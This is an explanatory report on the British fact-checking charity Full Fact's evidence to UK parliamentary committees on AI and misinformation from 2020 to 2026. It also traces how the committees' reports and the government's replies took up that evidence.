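# Full Fact's evidence to UK parliamentary committees on AI and misinformation

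## What is Full Fact, and what has it told Parliament since 2020?

Full Fact is a British charity that checks claims made by politicians, public institutions, the media and internet users. It asks people to correct their errors, campaigns for rules that would make false claims rarer, and builds AI software for monitoring public debate. Since 2020 its staff have given evidence to parliamentary committees about online misinformation (false or misleading information, called disinformation when spread to deceive) and, increasingly, about AI. Will Moy, then its chief executive, represented it at three hearings between 2020 and 2023.

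Much of that evidence concerned companies that pay Full Fact. In the House of Lords Democracy and Digital Technologies Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2020), Moy declared grants from Facebook, now part of Meta, for fact-checking technology, and fees for checking posts on its platform. He also declared money from Google, which had chosen Full Fact as one of 20 winners of its worldwide competition for socially useful AI projects. He made a similar declaration in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2021). In the House of Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), he said that Full Fact's largest funder provided roughly 15% of its funding and that about 2,500 people gave every month. In its written evidence on modernising elections, Full Fact again declared funding from Meta.

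Full Fact's income from the platforms matters because Moy advised Parliament on how to treat them. In 2020 he recommended that other platforms copy Facebook's fact-checking scheme, which would have meant more paid work for organisations like his. Jenni Sargent of First Draft, a non-profit that trains journalists and also took platform money, told the same hearing she worried that fact-checking groups were springing up to collect the fees. Moy answered such doubts by pointing out that Full Fact had joined on condition that it could publish regular reports on the scheme's faults. Perhaps the better test is whether his requests suited his funders, and on the whole they did not. He wanted a regulator with power to make the companies hand over data, and he told peers to disregard the companies' claims about their AI unless someone independent had verified them.

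### How committees handle evidence

A select committee is a group of MPs or peers that investigates a subject. It calls for evidence, publishes the submissions it accepts under reference numbers, questions invited witnesses in public and then publishes a report with recommendations to government. Ministers reply in writing, saying which recommendations they accept. The process can be slow. MPs opened the inquiry for the House of Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Trusted voices* (2024) in July 2022, took 53 written submissions, held six hearings and published the report in April 2024. The government replied that November, after a general election had brought a new government to power.

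A public bill committee is a temporary group of MPs that examines one bill clause by clause, sometimes after hearing witnesses. Neither it nor a select committee can bind ministers. Unlike a select committee, it can amend the bill, but the government normally has a majority on it and the whole House can reverse its changes.

Parliament can therefore take up a witness's evidence to different degrees. A committee may cite the evidence in a report, and may also recommend what the witness asked for. The government may then accept that recommendation, and the measure may become law. Committees often quote witnesses whose advice they then decline, so a citation does not show agreement. Even when a committee recommends what a witness asked for, that witness may not have caused the recommendation, because several witnesses usually ask for much the same thing.

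Parliament's records confirm the hearings and submissions below. The latest is the House of Commons Housing, Communities and Local Government Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), which lists Phoebe Arnold, Full Fact's policy and partnerships manager, as a witness. The true total is higher, since Moy told MPs in 2023 that he had testified to their committee many times.

| Date | Committee and subject | Evidence from Full Fact |
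|---|---|---|
| 28 January 2020 | House of Lords Democracy and Digital Technologies Committee: democracy and digital technologies | Oral (Will Moy) |
| 23 February 2021 | House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee: freedom of expression online | Oral (Will Moy) |
| 24 January 2023 | House of Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, sub-committee on online harms and disinformation: misinformation and trusted voices | Oral (Will Moy); written (MTV0050) |
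| 2023 | House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee: large language models | Written (LLM0058) |
| 19 May 2026 | House of Commons Housing, Communities and Local Government Committee: modernising elections | Oral (Phoebe Arnold); written (MEL 240) |

### Automation and its limits

Moy gave his fullest account of AI in February 2021, when Viscount Colville of Culross asked whether it was too blunt a tool for fact checking. YouTube had reported that removals doubled and many more appeals succeeded after it cut back its human moderators. Moy agreed that there was a problem and described two jobs that software was doing.

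Claim-matching software starts with a claim that a person has already checked and looks for other places where it appears. Fact checkers can use the results to follow up repeats, but platforms may use them to label or remove posts, and then errors affect users. Facebook had just banned posts that mentioned Plymouth Hoe, a place in Devon, because its software took "hoe" for an insult. A police force's post warning the public about Covid scams was itself given a warning label, apparently because "Covid" and "scam" appeared close together. Matching software can also miss repeats, but Moy thought the pandemic had pushed every political incentive towards removing too much.

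The other job, which Full Fact's staff jokingly called robo-checking, is deciding without human help whether a claim is true. In early 2021, Full Fact had software that could test the sentence "the economy is growing" by fetching figures from the Office for National Statistics. It handled only simple English text, and the method failed if "in Northamptonshire" or "in my experience" was added to the sentence. Language models have since made differences in wording a much smaller obstacle, but a better model can't supply an authoritative figure where none exists. Moy put some of the blame for this lack of figures on public authorities that publish too little good information.

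He also doubted that software could apply the law on speech. Courts ask whether a speaker had a reasonable excuse or could have foreseen the effect, and the algorithms he knew could not be used to determine either. Parliament would have to choose between cruder laws and error-prone enforcement. Lucas Graves, an American academic who studies fact checkers and testified beside him, saw uses for AI in finding claims and spotting repeated ones, but wanted a person involved even when the question was narrowly statistical.

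The House of Lords Democracy and Digital Technologies Committee's *Digital Technology and the Resurrection of Trust* (2020) describes a Google search error involving Full Fact. In late 2019, when people asked Google whether Muslims pay council tax, the top result was that they do not, with Full Fact given as the source. Full Fact had published a fact check of that claim with the correct machine-readable label, but Google's system had shown the claim instead of the verdict. When the committee raised the case, Google's Vint Cerf replied that machine learning systems can be brittle. The committee called this response "intellectually remote".

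By January 2023 Full Fact was using its own software to monitor Parliament, most major media publications and selected social media. The software picked out factual claims and flagged those that Full Fact had checked before. Staff then chose which claims deserved attention, partly by consulting a monthly Ipsos poll on the issues that worry the public. Moy had told peers in 2021 that the aim was to get information to staff faster, not to replace them. Georgina Lee of Channel 4 News's FactCheck was warier, saying that she would have to check any verdict a machine gave her, so she might as well have done the work herself.

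ChatGPT was then less than two months old, and the MP Kevin Brennan mentioned that he had recently delivered a Commons speech written by a chatbot. Moy called the technology a "game changer" for public debate because anyone could now produce text, images, video and even datasets that seemed to support almost any proposition. He likened the danger to Russia's conduct after the Salisbury poisonings, when it put out many conflicting explanations without trying to convince people of any one of them. As a remedy, he proposed provenance, meaning technical ways to trace content such as a photograph from its original source to the person who sees it, and he wanted governments to back the industry's early efforts. He was making a forecast and offered no measurements. Full Fact returned to the subject later that year in its submission on large language models.

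### What the platforms would not show

Full Fact depends on platforms for most of its audience. Moy estimated in 2021 that ten times as many people saw its checks on Google's search pages as on its own website. He could not say whether the companies showed all of its checks, or what else they did with them. If a company privately used fact checks to train a system for spotting falsehoods, a mistake in those checks would be invisible and nobody would be accountable for it.

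Moy knew Facebook better than any other platform. The House of Lords Democracy and Digital Technologies Committee described how the company's fact-checking scheme works. Facebook gives fact checkers a queue of suspect posts, they choose what to check from the queue or outside it, and Facebook pays them for each article. It then shows posts rated false to fewer people, which it says cuts their spread by 80%. Moy told peers in 2020 that the scheme was valuable, above all for election interference, emergencies and health, but that Facebook should say more about how well it worked and let outsiders assess it.

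A year later, Moy called for legislation. The government planned to make platforms publish annual reports, but he wanted real-time information on suspected misinformation and what the companies did about it, along with independent scrutiny of their AI. He said Ofcom, the communications regulator, should have the same power as the Financial Conduct Authority, which can demand information from firms at the time and in the form it chooses, and he asked the committee to recommend this.

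In 2023 he was more worried about the platforms as customers. A few powerful buyers faced many suppliers, including Full Fact, and treated them as interchangeable. He expected price and quality to fall together. Maher (2023) highlighted that warning in *Fact-checkers need to learn from 'disinformation merchants' to grab more attention*, an article for the trade paper Press Gazette.

### The freedom to be wrong

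Moy preferred to start by giving people information to judge for themselves, and did not ask Parliament to have falsehoods removed. He told peers in 2021 that freedom of expression includes the freedom to be wrong, and that the law rarely if ever punishes a statement merely for being false. Where speech had to be restricted, he wanted elected politicians to set the limits. In 2020 he had called it "laughable" that internet companies should do so, and blamed Parliament for leaving it to them. He did not want ministers to act alone either. During the pandemic the culture secretary had summoned the companies and, according to Moy, essentially ordered them to take down as much misinformation about 5G mobile networks as possible, with no parliamentary process to oversee the order.

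Moy also used the 5G scare as an example of what could be done instead of removing content. Full Fact had noticed the rumours a year before the government responded, and had urged Public Health England to publish reliable information about the health effects. The agency did not, and people went on to harass telecoms engineers and attack buildings. Moy asked whether earlier information would have worked better than late removals, though this can't be tested now.

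He advised passing legislation "little and often" and revising it as understanding grew. He thought it a mistake to create one broad duty of care and leave a regulator to make what were really democratic choices. He expected the argument over free speech and harm to last at least 30 years. Sargent replied that 30 years of debate would be dangerous.

### What the committees did with it

The 2020 Lords committee made the most use of Full Fact. Its report cites Moy, the charity's publications and its polling from the 2019 election, in which 76% of the public agreed that false and dishonest claims were misleading voters. The committee sided with Moy on Facebook's scheme. Karim Palant of Facebook had argued that outsiders could already assess the scheme from data released to academics. Peers disagreed because researchers could not see the queue, and they proposed research commissioned through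 Ofcom. They also recommended compulsory audits of algorithms and a right for regulators to obtain the information they need. These proposals matched Full Fact's requests on transparency.

The peers' recommendations matched Full Fact's views less closely on how the law should be designed. Peers wanted the planned Online Harms Bill, which became the Online Safety Act 2023, to cover misinformation, and they built on the duty of care that Moy had criticised. Full Fact (2020) still welcomed the report on the day it was published, including the proposal to extend that duty to actions that undermine democracy. Whether the Act deals adequately with misinformation was still in dispute when the Commons science committee reported in 2025.

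The freedom of expression inquiry ended in July 2021 with the report *Free for all?*. According to UK Parliament's *Threat to free speech from planned ‘legal but harmful’ online content regulation* (2021), peers warned that the government's plans for legal but harmful content endangered free speech, and wanted existing law properly enforced instead. They shared Moy's concern for free speech, but he had told them that current laws were impossible to enforce at internet scale. Computer Weekly reported that the peers also found platforms' moderation often inconsistent and opaque. This finding matches Moy's complaint, but it is not a recommendation for the Ofcom power he wanted.

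The report did cite Moy, who had read the committee a line from an older Full Fact publication about a "moral panic" over fake news that was causing "frightening overreactions". He immediately added that bad information ruins lives. When the Lords debated the report in October 2022, a peer who was scornful of fact checkers' credentials quoted only the "moral panic" line to support doubts about online safety regulation (Parallel Parliament, *Freedom of Expression (Communications and Digital Committee Report) Debate*, 2022).

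The 2023 hearing was the most hostile of the three because of a Full Fact campaign unrelated to AI. Full Fact wanted backbench MPs to be able to mark errors in Hansard, the official record, as ministers could. Rupa Huq said its repeated requests that she correct a figure she had quoted from a newspaper felt like bullying. Clive Efford supported the change but thought the campaign smeared all MPs. Both were still on the committee when it published *Trusted voices*, which quotes Moy respectfully on what good fact checking looks like.

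That report, by the House of Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee, has no chapter on AI, and the committee chose not to revisit the Online Safety Act. The report comes closest to Full Fact's proposals on media literacy, the skill of judging what one reads and sees. Full Fact had called for a media literacy strategy with statutory force in its written evidence. The committee cited this request but recommended only that ministers assess their existing strategy and publish a new one.

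## What did Full Fact tell the Lords inquiry on large language models, and was it used?

Full Fact sent the inquiry one written submission (LLM0058), and the committee cited it once, in a footnote that also names three other submissions. The footnote supports a warning that AI would let people produce disinformation on a new scale. The committee also asked ministers to do more against disinformation before the coming elections, but did not credit Full Fact with that idea.

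### The inquiry

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which had questioned Moy about freedom of expression in 2021, ran the inquiry. Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they generate text by predicting sequences of words. UK Parliament's *Large language models* (2023) gives 7 July 2023 as the opening date, and UK Parliament announced a deadline of 5 September for written evidence. The committee heard 41 witnesses and reviewed more than 900 pages of submissions. Its report, *Large language models and generative AI*, came out on 2 February 2024.

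A little over three months before the inquiry began, the government published a White Paper on AI regulation. It proposed that existing regulators, rather than a new AI regulator, apply five principles in their own sectors, including safety and fairness. The principles would not have the force of law. Much of the inquiry examined whether this plan would work for language models.

The call for evidence asked how large language models would develop over three years, and what opportunities and risks they would bring. It also asked whether the White Paper was adequate, whether regulators had the expertise they needed, what other measures might work, and how Britain compared with the EU, the US and China. None of the questions was about misinformation. The introduction mentioned disinformation once, in a list with hacking, fraud and scams, and a note said the committee would look at other kinds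 of generative AI in less depth than text. Full Fact's main concern was therefore peripheral to the inquiry. The final report devotes four of its 259 numbered paragraphs to misinformation and a whole chapter to copyright.

### A shared footnote

The report cites Full Fact in a sentence that makes two claims: that language models could generate false text on a scale not feasible before, and that models that also handle images and sound could make deepfakes that even experts found increasingly hard to identify. The footnote lists Full Fact beside the Alan Turing Institute, the counter-disinformation company Logically, and a group of academics that included Jeffrey Howard of University College London. Because the footnote covers both claims, it is unclear which of them Full Fact made. The report attributes nothing else to Full Fact's submission (LLM0058) and does not indicate what the charity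 wanted peers to recommend.

Peers had plenty of other support for the warning. The National Cyber Security Centre, a government agency, judged that people would "almost certainly" use language models to fabricate content, and it expected more advanced deepfake campaigns before the next national vote. Dame Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the committee she was "extremely worried". The warning would probably have appeared in much the same words without Full Fact's evidence. It was also close to the forecast Moy had given MPs in January 2023, and a year later most of the evidence for it was still expert prediction.

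Logically got much more attention. Its chief executive, Lyric Jain, gave oral evidence as well as a written submission, and the committee devoted a paragraph to his figures. He estimated that the Russian campaign against the 2016 US election had cost at least $10 million, and that a private individual could now generate comparable material for $1,000. He added that the safeguards on AI models were stopping only 15% of prompts related to disinformation.

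Both figures came from a company whose business is countering disinformation, and the committee printed them without comment. The first is concrete enough for a committee to quote, but it compares the cost of an entire campaign with the cost of producing its content. Cheap text does not remove the cost of running fake accounts and winning an audience.

An invitation to testify may have helped Jain, but it can't be the whole explanation. Like Full Fact, the Royal Academy of Engineering and OpenAI sent only written evidence, yet peers quoted both by name several times. Perhaps their submissions were closer to the committee's main questions.

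The same paragraph of the report covers accidental misinformation. Language models sometimes invent plausible answers, known as hallucinations, which can mislead users without anyone intending it. This is close to Full Fact's daily work, but the committee cited the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI on this point. The Royal Academy of Engineering had pointed out that no regulator was directly responsible for the accuracy of language models. In response, peers recommended cross-sector guidance on problems that fall outside any one regulator's remit.

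### More work before the elections

The committee treated disinformation as a security risk, along with cyber attacks, terrorism and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. It thought that language models would mostly make existing kinds of wrongdoing easier and cheaper over the next three years. It rated the immediate security risks from minor to moderate on the scale in the government's National Risk Register, which grades events by deaths, casualties and economic cost. A moderate rating can mean up to 200 deaths or losses of hundreds of millions of pounds.

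Disinformation is hard to rate on that scale. The committee's reasonable worst case was interference that undermined confidence in a national election and led to a long dispute over whether the result was valid. None of the scale's three measures covers loss of trust, and the committee did not attempt an estimate.

Before finishing the report, the committee wrote to ask the government what it was doing about these risks. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, replied on 16 January 2024. On disinformation, he listed the Defending Democracy Taskforce, the National Security Online Information Team and an Election Cell, along with the Online Safety Act, media literacy and international partnerships. He would not say whether any of this work was expanding.

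The committee's recommendation followed from that reply. In paragraph 128 it told the government to work with industry to scale up existing measures against all four security risks, and to publish its progress and plans in its response to the report. It asked for "a particular focus on disinformation in the context of upcoming elections". The committee wanted ministers to move faster on disinformation even though its main complaint was that they had become too preoccupied with AI safety and were neglecting the opportunities.

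Paragraph 128 asked ministers to do more of what they were already doing and let them decide how. It did not propose that platforms disclose anything to fact checkers or the public. McLean had called for a public awareness campaign, which would have suited Full Fact because it wanted a stronger media literacy strategy. Peers mentioned her suggestion but did not adopt it.

### Full Fact's position in 2024

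Full Fact's views at the time are clearer from its *Full Fact Report 2024*, which was published that April and written for the public rather than for this inquiry. Full Fact (2024) argued that generative AI was making misinformation harder to address effectively. It wanted a fresh look at the rules that govern public information, "from media literacy to legislation and regulation", and called on politicians to champion honesty and transparency and protect freedom of expression. The report has chapters on the Online Safety Act, the regulation of AI, platforms' policies, technical standards and the data that fact checkers need.

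Full Fact called AI potentially "an enormous force for good" and mentioned that fact checkers and journalists in more than 20 countries used its automated tools. No technology company funded this report. Full Fact thanked the Nuffield Foundation, an independent charitable trust that had by then supported five of its reports.

The committee concluded in paragraph 187 that extensive primary legislation aimed solely at language models was not appropriate at that stage, because the technology was too new and the risk of stifling innovation too great. Witnesses had disagreed about this. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, wanted lawmakers to start early and give developers no "free pass". Rachel Coldicutt of Careful Industries, a research organisation, saw dangers both in rushing and in waiting for harm to appear, and cited the slow progress of the Online Safety Act as a warning.

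Paragraph 187 is compatible with what Full Fact wanted, though it sounds like a rejection. The committee ruled out one kind of statute for the time being and treated wider AI legislation as outside its inquiry. Full Fact asked for a review of the rules on information in general, which could be done by amending existing law. The committee neither supported nor opposed this request.

### Where the committee came closer

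Some of the recommendations resemble requests Moy had made at earlier hearings. In 2021 he asked for Ofcom to have the power to demand information from platforms, and for independent scrutiny of their AI. The 2024 report recommended that the main regulators responsible for AI all be able to gather information about AI processes and carry out audits, with meaningful sanctions for serious wrongdoing.

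The committee had reached this view through its own survey. It wrote to ten regulators about their readiness and found that many lacked the expertise for technical audits or the power to obtain information from developers. Ofcom was among the better prepared, with 60 data scientists and machine learning experts, although none of its staff worked solely on AI governance. The recommendation would have partly achieved what Moy wanted, but it is a weak example of Full Fact's influence because it came from this survey.

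Moy had also warned peers in 2020 not to rely on companies' unverified claims about their own AI. The 2024 committee similarly thought it naive to expect voluntary agreements with developers to be enough in the long term. It recommended compulsory safety tests for the most powerful and risky models. The government would see the results and could suspend a release or order a recall. Those powers were for credible threats to public safety, so ordinary false claims, even in large numbers, would probably not have qualified.

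Peers had asked the government to publish a register of AI risks. In paragraph 162, they recommended that it include risks to society and that civil society organisations, such as Full Fact, help to draw up that part. But the committee had treated disinformation as a security risk, and its section on societal risks deals mainly with discrimination and data protection. On a strict reading of the recommendation, ministers could have consulted civil society about biased recruitment software and left disinformation to security officials.

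The committee barely took up provenance, the remedy that Moy had recommended to MPs in 2023. It mentioned watermarking, which embeds a detectable mark in AI output, among subjects that future technical standards might cover. It also wanted the government's AI Safety Institute to find ways of tracking models after their release. It did not recommend in either passage that people should be able to trace the origin of what they see.

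The copyright chapter is also relevant to Moy's worry about companies privately training systems on Full Fact's work. The committee recommended that a planned code of practice include a way for rightsholders to check the data used to train models. Publishers and authors had pressed for this because they wanted to be paid. A fact checker could have used the same check to learn whether its articles were in a training set, but not what the system did with them.

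### The government's reply

The government responded on 2 May 2024, nine weeks before the general election. The committee's chair, Baroness Stowell of Beeston, wrote to the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, the same day. Stowell (2024) was pleased that ministers agreed with the committee about the stakes, the trends and the overall approach. This general agreement does not show that ministers accepted the request for faster work on disinformation, or the role for civil society in the risk register.

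The advice against a law on language models matched ministers' existing policy. Camrose had told the committee in November 2023 that he had no philosophical objection to legislation and expected binding requirements eventually, but that the government preferred a non-statutory approach for now.

The public disagreement was about other matters. In Computer Weekly's *Lords say government must ‘go beyond’ current approach to LLMs*, Stowell criticised the government's position on copyright, which she called "inadequate and deteriorating", and its failure to make competition in AI an explicit policy aim.

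Peers debated the report on 21 November 2024, more than nine months after its publication and after the election that the committee had wanted ministers to prepare for. The House of Lords' *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) records that Stowell moved that the House take note of the report, a motion that commits ministers to nothing. Lord Vallance of Balham replied for the Labour government, which had not written the White Paper or the May response.

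### Later inquiries on news and media literacy

The committee then moved to subjects closer to Full Fact's work. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (2024) published *The Future of News*, and in 2025 it began an inquiry into media literacy under a new chair, Baroness Keeley. It is unconfirmed whether Full Fact gave evidence to either inquiry, so neither can count for or against its influence. The committee's first witnesses on media literacy were Sander van der Linden, a social psychologist at Cambridge, and Mhairi Aitken, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute.

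The Lords debated the media literacy report on 16 March 2026. According to the House of Lords' *Media Literacy (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2026), the chair opened by quoting the 2020 report of the Democracy and Digital Technologies Committee, which had warned that people no longer knew "who or what to trust". She thought the problem was more urgent now because social media and generative AI had changed how people produce and consume information. Moy had given evidence to the 2020 committee, which cited him in its report, but the words she quoted were the committee's own.

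## Do committees agree with Full Fact that the Online Safety Act fails on misinformation?

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which has looked at the question most closely, agrees with Full Fact. In *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025), the MPs concluded that the Online Safety Act 2023 "was not designed to tackle misinformation". They thought it would have done little to stop the falsehoods that fed the riots of summer 2024. Full Fact had sent them evidence, but the MPs recommended somewhat different remedies, most of which the government rejected.

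### What the Act leaves out

Full Fact set out its legal argument in April 2026, in written evidence on modernising elections (MEL 240), starting with the Act's scope. The Act requires platforms to deal with illegal content and content that harms children, so they have to act on a false claim only if it falls into one of those categories, for example because it stirs up racial hatred. Most false claims that mislead adults about politics fall into neither.

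Foreign interference is one of the Act's priority offences, which carry additional duties for platforms. Full Fact regarded it as the Act's main measure against electoral disinformation, but objected that the offence is hard to prove, that the damage may come before anyone can establish illegality, and that it doesn't cover purely domestic campaigns. To show how much this gap might matter, Full Fact quoted Meta's evidence to the Commons Foreign Affairs Committee that it had taken down 250 networks of coordinated fake activity across 70 countries, roughly half of them wholly or partly domestic. That is a worldwide count of networks, so it gives little idea of the problem in Britain.

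In September 2025 a minister pointed out that the Act covers some election offences, including false statements about candidates and undue influence on voters. Full Fact replied that these are not priority offences and that Ofcom's guidance on judging illegal content omits them. Under the Act's "safe harbour", platforms need only take the preventive measures in Ofcom's codes of practice, so a platform can comply without doing anything specific about lies about a candidate. Full Fact wanted Parliament to add the main electoral offences to the priority list and Ofcom to put them in its codes.

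The Act contains one offence aimed at falsehood itself, which is sending a message that one knows to be false with the intention of causing "non-trivial psychological or physical harm". Full Fact does not account for this offence when it claims that the Act covers misinformation only incidentally, but the offence has not been much use so far. Police arrested one X user under it after the Southport murders, and the case ended without a charge for lack of evidence. Ofcom told MPs that companies would not find the offence easy to identify, and declined X's request for clear examples. The offence also does not cover people who pass on a rumour because they believe it.

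### The two draft duties

Full Fact's more ambitious proposal would add sections 34A, 34B and 34C to the Act. They would apply to the largest services, meaning social media platforms that recommend content and have more than 34 million UK users (or more than 7 million if users can reshare posts), and general search engines with more than 7 million UK users.

Each company would have to assess whether its service could seriously damage civic discourse, elections, public security, public health or fundamental rights. It would do this at least once a year and before introducing any feature likely to change those risks materially. The assessment would cover recommendation algorithms, advertising, moderation and the use of fake accounts to manipulate the service, and Ofcom would receive a written record. Section 34B would require the company to take proportionate steps to reduce the risks it had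 found, such as adjusting its recommendations, limiting the spread of content during a crisis or making reliable public information easier to find. Ofcom would issue codes of practice under section 34C after consulting the Electoral Commission, health authorities and independent researchers.

The draft is modelled on the EU's Digital Services Act, which already requires very large platforms and search engines to assess and mitigate "systemic risks". The draft omits one of Full Fact's simpler requests, which was to add false statements about candidates to the priority list.

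Full Fact also drafted a media literacy duty that would require the same companies to run their services in ways that help users judge whether content is accurate and authentic, and understand why an algorithm has shown it to them. Suggested measures, none of them compulsory, include prompts to think before sharing, user controls over recommendations, and labels on AI-generated content "where reasonably practicable". Ofcom would set minimum standards in a code, but a company could use other methods if it showed that they worked at least as well.

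Full Fact wanted to attach both duties to the Representation of the People Bill, which would lower the voting age to 16. Amendments must fall within a bill's scope, and Commons officials in the Public Bill Office advise on whether they do. Full Fact knew this would be difficult, so it wrote the media literacy duty as a free-standing clause linked to the new young voters, hoping to avoid amending the Online Safety Act. The office rejected the clause because the bill's purpose did not cover Ofcom's functions or new duties on online services. Sections 34A to 34C would amend the Act directly, and Full Fact said only that the office would probably reject them too.

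The office did turn down an amendment from another organisation, the Online Safety Act Network, that would have required Ofcom to write a code on the abuse of candidates. The Speaker's Conference, a parliamentary inquiry into the abuse of candidates and MPs, had already urged ministers to consider an elections code for social media. The rulings were procedural and did not address the merits of either idea.

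### An inquiry into the 2024 riots

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee opened its inquiry in November 2024. That July, a teenager had murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport, and within hours social media users falsely identified the killer as a Muslim asylum seeker. False or unfounded claims about the killer received 155 million views on X in less than two weeks. Rioters attacked mosques and migrants.

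Full Fact sent two written submissions (SMH0047 and SMH0070) but did not testify. The witness on fact checking was Lyric Jain of Logically, who had also appeared before the Lords inquiry on large language models. The report cites Full Fact in four paragraphs, three of which mention it only in footnotes. One footnote lists it with four other submissions as support for the report's central finding that the Act would not have covered much of the content behind the unrest.

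Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, then the minister for online safety, disputed that finding. She told MPs that the Act would have made a "real" and "material" difference, because Ofcom could have insisted that platforms take down illegal posts. She was probably right about explicit calls for violence, but most people who repeated the false name were not breaking the law. Representatives of Meta, TikTok and X could not tell the committee whether the Act would have changed their response.

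Other footnotes draw on Full Fact's criticism of Meta, which announced in January 2025 that it would replace fact checkers in the United States with Community Notes, a system used by X in which volunteers write corrections. A note appears only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. Full Fact objected that the system puts consensus ahead of accuracy and that most proposed notes never appear. The MPs included the point about consensus in their summary of the system's drawbacks. Full Fact had a financial interest in this argument, since Meta pays it for fact checking in Britain.

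Full Fact's influence is easiest to see on a smaller matter, the name of an Ofcom committee. The Act required Ofcom to set up an advisory committee on disinformation and misinformation, which Ofcom launched in April 2025 as the Online Information Advisory Committee. Full Fact called the name "bland, vague and disappointing". The MPs quoted this, noted that explicit mentions of disinformation and misinformation in the terms of reference had fallen from nine to one, and concluded that the new name suggested a change of emphasis. Ofcom assured them that misinformation would still be the advisory committee's main focus.

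The committee's chair, the Labour MP Chi Onwurah, contributed an essay to Full Fact's 2025 annual report, which came out in May, after the committee's last hearing but before it agreed its own report. *The Online Safety Act must go further* (Onwurah, 2025) argued that the Act did not clearly address content that is legal but harmful, partly because of concerns about free expression and definitions of truth. It is impossible to tell who persuaded whom. Four Labour MPs and one Conservative agreed the committee's report without recorded dissent, and many witnesses besides Full Fact had made the same criticism of the Act.

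### How closely the recommendations matched

Full Fact welcomed the report the day it came out and, in *An Urgent Call for Action* (2025), asked for a review of the Act once it was fully in force, an Ofcom-led system for handling misinformation in a crisis, and duties on systemic risk like those in the EU.

The committee came close to the last of these. It wanted platforms to assess and report on the risks of legal but harmful content, including the role of their recommendation algorithms. It also wanted Ofcom and the government to confirm that companies must act on every risk they identify, whether or not a code mentions it. That would have dealt with Full Fact's complaint about the safe harbour. The MPs noted that the Electoral Commission, the campaign group Global Witness and a group of academics, rather than Full Fact, had recommended the EU's approach, but did not expressly endorse it.

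The MPs wanted Ofcom's planned crisis protocol to deal directly with misinformation and to include generative AI services. When Ofcom opened its consultation, Full Fact found that it covered only crises involving certain kinds of illegal content.

The committee went further than Full Fact's later draft. It proposed that the government compel platforms to demote content that fact-checkers have found misleading, or that cites unreliable sources, where it could cause significant harm. Parallel Parliament's *Social Media* (2025) records Onwurah presenting the idea to the Commons a week after publication.

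Full Fact said that the committee had recommended that platforms work closely with independent fact checkers, but the committee's report was more cautious. MPs worried that X and Meta were favouring crowd-sourced notes without clear evidence that these would protect users, but they did not recommend fact checkers as the solution. They asked for independent research comparing fact checkers, crowd-sourced notes and automated detection, after which Ofcom could advise on the best combination. Some evidence supported fact checking, such as a 2021 study that found it reduced false beliefs in all four countries tested, including Britain. Critics said that it was slow and inconsistent and reached far fewer people than the original falsehoods.

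Full Fact and the committee agreed that Britain needed new rules on generative AI, but the report's chapter on generative AI relies on other witnesses. Baroness Jones told the inquiry that the Act covered generative AI, but Ofcom said the legal position on chatbots was "not entirely clear". The Act applies to a service that lets users share content with one another, searches more than one website or produces pornography, so a chatbot that does none of these may fall outside it.

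The MPs wanted legislation to remove the doubt. AI companies would have to give Ofcom risk assessments, explain their safeguards and provide data to independent researchers. They would also have to label AI-generated media automatically, with metadata and visible watermarks that nobody could remove. This requirement is much stricter than the labelling in Full Fact's draft, and it may not be achievable, since people can crop out or paint over a visible mark.

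### What the government accepted

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published replies from the government and Ofcom on 17 October 2025. According to PoliticsHome's *There'll Be More Southport-Style Riots If Government Doesn't Tackle Misinformation, Committee Warns*, ministers agreed with many of the committee's conclusions but rejected several of its main recommendations.

The government refused to legislate on generative AI, insisting that the Act already covered it. According to *Social Media, Misinformation and Harmful Algorithms*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin, the government also cited work by its AI Security Institute and by Ofcom. Onwurah said that the committee was not convinced, and that more would clearly need to be done because the technology was developing so fast.

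Ministers and Ofcom also opposed wider duties on misinformation and algorithms because they considered existing powers sufficient, according to MLex's *UK government, online regulator reject call for tougher rules for algorithms* (2025). UKTN's *Government is leaving the public exposed to digital misinformation crisis* (2025) reports that the government took this position because it believed the Act already dealt with the worst misinformation, by which it meant misinformation that affects children, and because it wanted to avoid damaging freedom of expression. The first reason does not answer the committee's point about Southport, where the false rumours had spread among adults.

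The committee had asked for a new category of regulation for small but risky platforms, where harmful material often starts before it reaches the large ones. Ministers and Ofcom resisted this as well. Full Fact's draft would not have covered these platforms either, because it applies only to the largest services.

The MPs wanted a new regulator for digital advertising, or at least wider powers for Ofcom, to stop companies profiting from harmful content. The government declined to take further measures. It wanted to protect the value of advertising to other businesses and referred to existing work by bodies such as the Advertising Standards Authority.

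Azzurra Moores, Full Fact's policy lead, called the response a "missed opportunity". UK Parliament's *Oral evidence transcript* (2026) lists a follow-up committee hearing on 24 March 2026, after which Meta sent written answers on subjects including the prevalence of misinformation. In April the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Correspondence from Chair to Secretary of State* (2026) urged ministers to reconsider its earlier recommendations on harmful algorithms. The government was still resisting in May, according to *Online safety, generative AI and misinformation* (2026) by Lewis Silkin, another law firm.

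### The free-speech objections

Some witnesses disputed the inquiry's premise. The Free Speech Union, a membership body that campaigns for free expression, argued in its evidence (SMH0059) that the committee's questions were not neutral, because they assumed far more harm from misinformation and algorithms than research had shown. It saw signs of a "moral panic", the phrase that Moy had quoted to peers in 2021. It also cited a 2022 study that estimated misinformation at about 0.1% of the news the British public consumes. That figure helps correct some of the more alarming claims, but it is an average, and a false rumour can be a tiny share of a year's news and still bring people onto the streets for one night.

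The union's more serious objection was that claims labelled misinformation today may turn out to be true. Its main example was the theory that Covid-19 came from a laboratory in Wuhan, which platforms suppressed early in the pandemic. In October 2020, Full Fact had treated the belief that the virus "was made in a lab" as a conspiracy theory. A year later the head of the World Health Organization wrote that nobody could rule out a laboratory accident.

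The comparison is slightly unfair to Full Fact, since a virus can escape from a laboratory without having been made there. But it does show a weakness in the committee's plan to demote fact-checked content, because a platform might keep suppressing a claim after the evidence had changed. The union also argued that companies will remove too much content, because they can be fined for leaving it up but risk little by taking it down. Moy had made a similar complaint about the pandemic.

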